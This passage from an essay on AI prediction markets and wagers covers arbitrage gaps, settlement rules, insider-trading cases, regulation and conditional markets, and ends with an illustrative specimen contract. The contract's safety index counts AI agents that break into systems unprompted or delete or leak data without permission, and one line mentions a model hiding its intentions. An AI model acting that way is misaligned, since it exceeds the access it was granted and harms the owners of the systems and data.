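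The Anthropic dispute was a harder test. Kalshi and Polymarket listed nearly the same question, whether the US government would declare the company a supply-chain risk. When Mowshowitz looked, a yes cost 37 cents on Kalshi and 22 on Polymarket, and he called these markets highly inefficient. A trader could have bought a yes for 22 cents on Polymarket and a no for 63 on Kalshi, and received $1 for 85 cents if both exchanges settled the same way. Both prices could have been right only if there was at least a 15 per cent chance that a government action would meet Kalshi's wording but not Polymarket's, which seems too high for two contracts so alike. Fees and the trouble of keeping money on two exchanges probably explain part of the gap.

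Fifteen points is half the difference between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates. Someone who checked only one exchange would have come away with quite a different view from someone who checked only the other.

Traders bet on what the judge will decide, so a price can also be a good forecast of the ruling but a poor forecast of the event itself. One Manifold trader noticed that a market on AGI stood well above a market on whether AI could make a film, which is odd if AGI can do whatever people can. Another explained that the AGI question's creator had deleted their account, so the site's moderators would have to decide what counted. In the market on economic trends, the creator settles the question based on their own impression of what economists think. That creator had to rule on whether a crash caused by a burst AI bubble would count as an effect of AI, and decided it wouldn't. Traders who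 had assumed it would count could have been right about the economy and still lost.

### Money that is locked up

Long contracts have a further problem, which doesn't depend on how well informed the traders are. A trader who buys a contract has to leave the money with the exchange until it settles or someone else buys it. If the money could earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere, and the contract pays $1 with probability *p* after *T* years, then:

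Highest price worth paying = *p* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening within ten years, and safe bonds pay 4 per cent a year, so that $1 grows to $1.48 over the decade. A contract that pays $1 at the end of the ten years if the event happens is worth 0.90 ÷ 1.48, or 61 cents, today. The opposite contract is worth 0.10 ÷ 1.48, or 7 cents. The price of a yes could then sit anywhere between 61 and 93 cents without giving anyone a reason to correct it. At 75 cents, a buyer of yes would do better with bonds, and so would a buyer of no, who would have to pay 25 cents for a contract worth 7. An onlooker who read the price as a 75 per cent chance would be 15 points below the estimate that every trader shared.

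The effect is smaller over short periods but still noticeable near 0 and 100 per cent. In February, Mowshowitz thought readers should treat the 95-cent price of the Claude 5 contract as roughly 100 per cent. Even a buyer certain of the release would have earned 5.3 per cent over ten months at that price, or about 6.3 per cent a year. That is better than a bond, but not by enough to attract much money to a contract with some risk in its wording. The Manifold prices on deBoer's conditions probably had the same fault.

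Exchanges can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on money in open contracts, and some do. Interest at the bond rate would bring the ten-year price in the example back to about 90 cents. But no payment from an exchange can help a trader who expects to be dead when the contract settles, so a market on extinction has the same defect as a private bet on it.

### Traders who already know the answer

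Someone who makes a private bet knows who is on the other side. On an exchange, the bettor usually sees only an account name. The opponent may already know the outcome, or may be a professional trading firm or even a business connected to the exchange. Yang reports in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* that regulators are looking into trading by connected businesses.

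In May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Spagnuolo used an account called AlphaRaccoon to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket over seven weeks in late 2025, and made about $1.2 million from confidential data. No court has yet tested these allegations. The contracts did not concern AI. The law firm Akin Gump describes more than 20 of them, all on Google's yearly list of the people its users search for most, and the government says Spagnuolo predicted nearly every one correctly.

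The FBI accused Spagnuolo of abusing "elevated access". Google, quoted in Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), said the tool was available to all its employees. Google's version is more worrying for AI markets, because it means any of those employees could have done the same. Many people at an AI company may also see a new model's test scores or release date weeks before the public does.

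OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report in *Wired*. The company did not identify the employee or the trades. Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets* adds that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events connected with OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts had staked $309,486 before the company launched its web browser. That pattern suggests insider trading, but outsiders who hear a rumour can also rush to open accounts.

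Employers and exchanges have responded with rules and penalties. OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and Google put Spagnuolo on leave. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000, after he made about $4,000 of trades, with a nearly perfect record, on markets about MrBeast's videos.

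Insider trades may not always make a market worse. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that exchanges have courted insiders because their bets add a "signal". If a laboratory had secretly built a far more capable model, the public might first learn of it from a jump in the price, and people worried about AI should value that warning. But the insider's profit comes from other traders, who will stop trading if this happens often, or from whoever subsidises the market. An employee who has bet on a serious AI incident also has an incentive not to prevent it, which is a good enough reason to ban insider trading on an index of safety.

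Companies can also change the result. If a contract depends on the highest published score on 31 December, a developer can decide the outcome by waiting until 2 January to publish. Few companies would delay an important product to win a bet, since they have far more to gain from sales, but an employee who decides when to submit a model to a leaderboard might delay the submission to win one.

People who care more about the headline than the money may also manipulate the price. Suppose a market on a serious AI accident runs on Hanson's rule with *b* = $10,000, and the true chance is 20 per cent. Someone who wanted the danger to look half as great could push the price down to 10 per cent at an average cost of only $444 (0.2 × $6,931 − 0.8 × $1,178), which a company with a reputation to protect could easily afford. Other traders can earn the $444 by pushing the price back, and the manipulator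 then has to pay again. Manipulation should therefore fail where many informed people are watching, but may well succeed in the neglected markets where most safety questions would be.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the main dispute is over whether contracts like Kalshi's are *swaps*, a type of financial contract that the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, or bets, which the states regulate. *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court sided with Kalshi in April. Another held in August that Kalshi's sports contracts are gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. In September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to decide. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) counts three appeals courts divided two to one, and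 three petitions before the Supreme Court. In October, the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah charged the company and its founders with felonies.

These cases are about sports betting. Federal law counts a contract as a swap if it depends on an event with potential economic consequences, and the release of a leading AI model fits that description better than a football score does. AI contracts might therefore remain legal even if a ruling ended sports betting on these exchanges. It is less certain that the exchanges would stay in business without their sports customers.

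The same question affects the insider cases. A note by the law firm Debevoise, *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), explains that the commodities charge against Spagnuolo rests on a rule against using confidential information, in breach of a duty, to trade swaps. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case, and the title of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) summarises the defence. Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, describes a similar case against an American soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's leader. The soldier has pleaded not guilty, and the swap question remains open for the trial.

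Traders are becoming less anonymous in any case. A new CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should help investigators, but the public still won't know who is on the other side of a trade. Spagnuolo allegedly used Polymarket's international platform, not the one the CFTC regulates.

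European regulators are much less welcoming. *ESMA Finds Prediction Markets Rife With Inside Trading and Unauthorised in EU* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the largest platforms are not authorised in the European Union, and that EU rules on yes-or-no financial contracts keep some of them from selling to ordinary customers. According to 24matins' *En Europe, Polymarket veut échapper au statut de site de paris* (2026), France and Spain block Polymarket, which wants European countries to treat it as a financial service. The United Kingdom is also wary. Real-money prices in a public market on AI risk would therefore come mainly from bets by people outside Europe.

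### What a market loses

People still know who won the Simon–Ehrlich wager in 1990 because both bettors were publicly named and had argued in public for years. Polymarket traders can bet under pseudonyms and don't have to explain their losses. Prosecutors say the name AlphaRaccoon was removed from a Polymarket account after people online began to suspect that a Google insider was behind it.

Unlike Simon and Ehrlich, traders in a public market can also sell before the bet is settled. Someone who buys at 20 cents and sells at 45 after an alarming news story makes 25 cents even if the event never happens. Traders can therefore profit by correctly predicting what other traders will do, even if they are wrong about AI.

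A market price also hides the disagreement the bet was supposed to test. At 35 cents, every trader may think the chance is 35 per cent, or the money may be split evenly between people who agree with Kokotajlo and people who agree with Erdil. Heavy trading suggests a split, but it doesn't show who believes what. If one camp has more money, or enjoys betting more, the price will move toward its view for reasons unrelated to evidence.

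Private bets and markets can offset some of each other's weaknesses. Manifold already lists markets on other people's bets, and in early 2025 its traders gave Caplan a 7 per cent chance of beating Barnett in a bet on whether an AI could pass his exams. This arrangement keeps two named people accountable for the result and adds odds set by outsiders. Those odds are also a useful check on the bettors' terms, as the Metaculus forecast was on Brundage's odds.

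### Markets on what a policy would do

In a *conditional market*, traders bet on how likely one event is if another happens first. They might buy a contract that pays $1 if there is a serious AI accident by 2030, on condition that the government passes a licensing law in 2027. If the law doesn't pass, the exchange returns everyone's money. A second contract makes the same bet on condition that the law doesn't pass. Hanson has proposed that governments choose policies by comparing the prices of such contracts.

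The comparison can mislead badly, because governments don't adopt policies at random. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that researchers make an alarming discovery about AI before the vote:

| | Chance the law passes | Chance of accident with the law | Chance of accident without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming discovery (20%) | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| No discovery (80%) | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The law lowers the risk in both rows. But it passes mostly when the danger is already high, so the contract conditional on the law passing should trade at about 14 cents, and the one conditional on it not passing at about 3. A newspaper could truthfully report that traders expect four times as many accidents with the law as without it. The traders would be right, because the prices reflect what the law's passage would reveal about the world, which is different from what the law would do.

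The cleanest fix is to let a lottery occasionally make the decision, and to refund all bets when it doesn't. An AI company could do this when choosing between two monitoring systems, but a legislature is unlikely to do it with a licensing law. It also helps if the decision-makers know nothing that the traders don't, because their choice then reveals less, though governments considering AI policy will often have seen secret test results.

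Refunds also make the problem of locked-up money worse. A trader who pays 50 cents for a one-year contract, and could earn 4 per cent elsewhere, needs an expected profit of 2 cents. If the condition has only a 10 per cent chance of being met, and the trader otherwise gets the money back without profit, the trader must think the contract is worth 70 cents to justify paying 50. Conditional prices on unlikely policies can therefore be far from accurate before anyone has a reason to correct them, and the strongest measures that the concerned side proposes, such as a worldwide pause in AI development, are among the least likely to pass.

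## What terms would a complete AI wager need?

Two people who bet privately have to write their own settlement rule, the agreed procedure for deciding who pays whom, whereas an exchange writes the contract for its traders. Each clause is meant to prevent a particular problem.

### The data

The bettors should identify their data precisely enough that a stranger could look it up. Otherwise each side can quote whichever data series suits it. Moll and MacAskill give the codes for their GDP series, A939RX, and for the consumer price index that adjusts their stakes. AI bettors also need to name the version of each test.

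A fallback clause says how to settle the bet if a source stops or changes. If a bet had depended on the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025, the losing side could have claimed that the contract had lapsed. The bettors can prevent this by listing substitute sources in order, with an arbiter's estimate as the last resort, which is the only fallback in Moll and MacAskill's bet.

The contract must also specify which revision of a figure counts, as theirs does for close calls. Otherwise, the loser can delay settlement in the hope of a more favorable revision. For bets on incidents, the contract needs a cutoff date for counting those discovered late.

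### Who decides?

Moll and MacAskill have put off choosing an arbiter until they need one. By then they will disagree about the result, and each will have a good idea which candidates would favour the other side. Naming the arbiter and a substitute at the start is safer.

In January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm and marked its answers 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, he sets out the terms of his subsequent bet with Barnett, at $500 a side. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. Caplan marks the exams. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept, who can throw out the exam and replace it with an earlier one.

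The appeal only partly protects Barnett. Tabarrok can't raise a mark, and if he throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett only gets his stake back. A dishonest marker could therefore turn a loss into a draw by marking every paper too harshly.

Caplan's marking so far gives no reason to suspect him of that. Within three months GPT-4 took the same exam, and Caplan gave it 73, well above the 60 needed for an A (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett ran the exam separately and gave only 66, although he had bet on a high score (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*). The two sets of answers differed, so the marks aren't strictly comparable. Still, on a question about the minimum wage, Caplan gave 17 out of 20 and Barnett gave 8 to essays that made much the same points, so the choice of marker matters even when the markers are honest.

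Using the most recent exams guards against leaked questions. Caplan first thought GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the exam, though friends assured him it hadn't. He then tried it on an exam for an entirely new course and reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the top score.

### The Turing test bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor divided the judging more evenly. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. In a Turing test, judges exchange typed messages with humans and a computer and try to identify the computer. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, each man or his nominee sits on a committee of three, and those two choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints someone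 with a middle-ground view. The two men can amend the rules only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent.

The committee picks three judges and three human *foils*, whom the judges must not know. In each trial, every judge interviews the four candidates (the computer and the three foils) for two hours each, a total of 24 hours. The judges then say whether each candidate is human and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

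A session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If an AI were so convincing that each judge ranked the candidates at random and called the lowest-ranked one a machine, it would pass a single trial 56 per cent of the time. Over three independent trials, its chance of passing the session would be 92 per cent if it needed one pass, 59 per cent if it needed two, and 18 per cent if it needed all three. The committee, which writes the detailed procedure, should set the required number before anyone sees a result.

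AI has already passed shorter versions of the test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 people, who each chatted with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character, and 36 per cent of the time when they did not. A replication used 15-minute chats.

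Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, so ability is probably no longer Kurzweil's main obstacle. But a two-hour test with a suspicious judge is much harder than a five-minute one, and somebody has to prepare a model to pass as a person, which most companies have no commercial reason to do. The Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* makes clear that only the Foundation's own test counts, so the San Diego result can't settle the bet. Anyone who calls for a session before the last one in 2029 has to pay for it. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

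### Death, cancellation and early concession

A void clause should stop an event outside the dispute from deciding the bet. Under the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett, Caplan's side keeps Barnett's $500 if either bettor dies or becomes unable to carry out the terms. Barnett could lose because Caplan died in 2028, even if AI had been getting As for years. Caplan's later bet with Karnofsky has better terms. Death or incapacity cancels the payment, but a backup adjudicator still names a winner. The grounds for cancelling should be few and specific, because a losing bettor will look for a way to cancel.

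The contract also needs a rule for early concession. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded their milestone bets years before the payoff dates, and *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* recounts that the fund manager Ted Seides conceded his bet against Warren Buffett in May 2017, when Buffett was about to win. Caplan did not concede after GPT-4's A. He thought he still had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning through luck, which is about right if AI has a nine-in-ten chance of an A on each exam. He also noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay. The bet allowed for expected inflation, but the payment does not adjust for unexpected inflation, so the loser can gain by delaying. His bet with Karnofsky adjusts the payment for inflation and requires the loser to pay and concede publicly within three months of a clear result.

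If the payment depends on an index, a bettor who concedes early must also agree with the other side on how much to pay. Simon could not have conceded the metals bet in 1985 without agreeing with Ehrlich on an amount, because the bet still had five years to run.

### Holding the money

*Escrow*, in which a third party holds both stakes, ensures that the winner is paid even if the loser disappears or runs out of money. Moll and MacAskill didn't use it and rely on reputation instead. They also split their five-person bet into three pairs, so MacAskill never has to collect from Ho.

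*Long Term Bets* describes two stronger arrangements. The bettors can share an investment account, which locks up their money but still leaves some room for cheating. Or they can use Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's scheme, where both donate at the start and the winner's chosen charity gets the money. According to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, donating the stakes avoids laws against wagering, and Long Bets keeps part of the investment growth to pay for judging later bets. Kapor and Kurzweil's $20,000 is in this scheme.

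The way the stakes grow can change a bet's odds. In one version of Barnett's bet on world output and energy use, described on Bet On It, his opponent owes the later value of $4,000 invested in a share fund in 2023 if Barnett wins, and Barnett owes the later value of $1,000 if he loses. At the stated odds, Barnett breaks even with a 20 per cent chance of winning. But if the fund grew tenfold in a world where he won and threefold otherwise, he would be risking $3,000 to win $40,000, and would break even with a 7 per cent chance. Adjusting the stakes for consumer prices instead avoids this problem.

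### A specimen wager

The following contract is an illustration with invented forecasts. It has separate indexes for capability and safety, so fast progress can't count as danger. The concerned bettor expects fast progress and mostly worsening incident rates, while the sceptical bettor expects slower progress and falling rates. A sceptic who expects fast progress could sign just the safety half.

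Both bettors publish their forecasts with the contract. In their bet on AI revenues, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) published probability estimates of about 25 and 4 per cent, alongside odds that imply 16.7 per cent.

| Index | Item, with the unit for its yearly change | Weight | Concerned forecast | Sceptical forecast | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | METR's time horizon (doublings) | 40% | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
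| Capability | Epoch Capabilities Index (points) | 30% | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Capability | A private test of office work (log-odds) | 30% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Safety | Break-ins by AI agents that no human told to attack, per hour of agent work (doublings) | 50% | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Safety | Data that agents deleted or leaked without permission, in cases per hour of agent work (doublings) | 50% | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

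A change of −1 doubling means the rate halves in a year. Both safety items are harms that a victim has to confirm, so staged tests of misbehaviour would need a separate bet.

Each item gets a score:

Score = (yearly change − midpoint) ÷ half the gap between the two forecasts

The score is 1 if the concerned forecast was exactly right and −1 if the sceptical one was. The contract limits it to between −2 and 2, so that one wild item can't decide everything. Each index is the weighted average of its scores, with a threshold of 0, and:

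Payment = $1,000 × Index

The sceptical bettor pays if this is positive, and the concerned bettor pays if it is negative. Neither can lose more than $2,000 on an index, whereas Simon's possible losses on the metals had no limit.

The remaining terms are:

- The base window is the calendar year 2026, and the final windows are 2028 and 2030. Capability measures are averages over each window. For incidents, the bettors divide the year's cases by the year's hours, and enter one case if there were none.
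- Each final window decides half the payment. Capability pays on 31 March 2029 and 2031. Safety pays on 31 December of those years, to allow for late discoveries, and the 2026 count closes on 31 December 2027 for the same reason.
- The deflator for safety is hours of agent work, which the five largest developers report to an auditor. On the office test, a model may spend at most $100 per task in 2026 dollars.
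- If a test saturates or changes, the testers run five named models on the old and new versions to link them. If they can't, the item's weight passes to the rest of its index.
- Each side names one arbiter, and those two choose a third before anyone signs. All three have named substitutes.
- If the law stops the leading developers from training new models for six months or more, the remaining capability payments are void. Safety payments continue. If a bettor dies, the heirs take over.
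- A bettor may concede an index early by paying the maximum for every remaining date.
- Each side puts $4,000 into inflation-linked government bonds, which a third party holds. Payments rise with US consumer prices.

Incident counts will be small, but the weights limit the effect of chance. If the true rate were eight confirmed break-ins in each of two windows, chance would typically move the first safety payment by about $90.

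### Three outcomes

The table assumes a steady pace, so both payoff dates give the same index. The payments are totals for the two dates.

| | Fast progress, falling rates | Fast progress, rising rates | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, doublings a year | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Epoch index, points a year | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| Office test, log-odds a year | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Capability index | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1.28 |
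| Break-in rate, doublings a year | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Data-loss rate, doublings a year | −1.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Safety index | −1.1 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Capability payment | $950 to concerned | $950 to concerned | $1,280 to sceptic |
| Safety payment | $1,100 to sceptic | $1,400 to concerned | $100 to sceptic |
| Net | $150 to sceptic | $2,350 to concerned | $1,380 to sceptic |

If progress is fast and failure rates fall, the sceptical bettor should concede that they misjudged the pace of progress, and should give up any argument for safety that relied on AI staying weak. The concerned bettor should concede that developers fixed these failures much faster than forecast, even as models became far more capable. The bettors should publish the two payments separately, because the net payment of only $150 would make the result look like a draw when each of them had been clearly wrong about one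 index.

If progress is fast and rates rise, the sceptical bettor has lost on both and should drop the claim that developers fix problems as they appear, at least for problems of this kind. The concerned bettor has no forecast to withdraw, but should admit that careless break-ins and lost data are much weaker evidence of a coming takeover than a model hiding its intentions.

If progress is slow, the concerned bettor should withdraw any warning that was tied to a date, but onlookers would learn very little about safety. The sceptical bettor has only $100 on that index, which is close to nothing, and should concede that nobody yet knows how safe much stronger models would be.

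### The weakest clause

The weakest term in the specimen wager is its safety deflator, hours of agent work. Suppose the first outcome has occurred and the concerned bettor owes $1,100. They could point out that companies had been putting more agents on each job. If the number of agents per job doubled every year, and each agent worked as long as before, the hours would double every year with no more work done. Measured per job, break-ins would have risen by 0.2 doublings a year and data losses would have fallen by only 0.2. The safety index would be 0.4, and the concerned bettor would collect $400.

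After losing $1,400 in the second outcome, the sceptical bettor could make the opposite objection. If models had become twice as fast every year, the hours would understate how much people were using AI. Correcting for that would turn the loss into a gain of $100.

Counting jobs instead of hours wouldn't help much, since a company can call a week's project one job or fifty. A better deflator would be the time skilled people would have needed for the same work, which the auditor could estimate from a random sample of agents' records. Those estimates are rough for long projects, as METR has found with its own tasks. The auditor would also need access until 2031 to the records of AI companies that haven't signed the contract.
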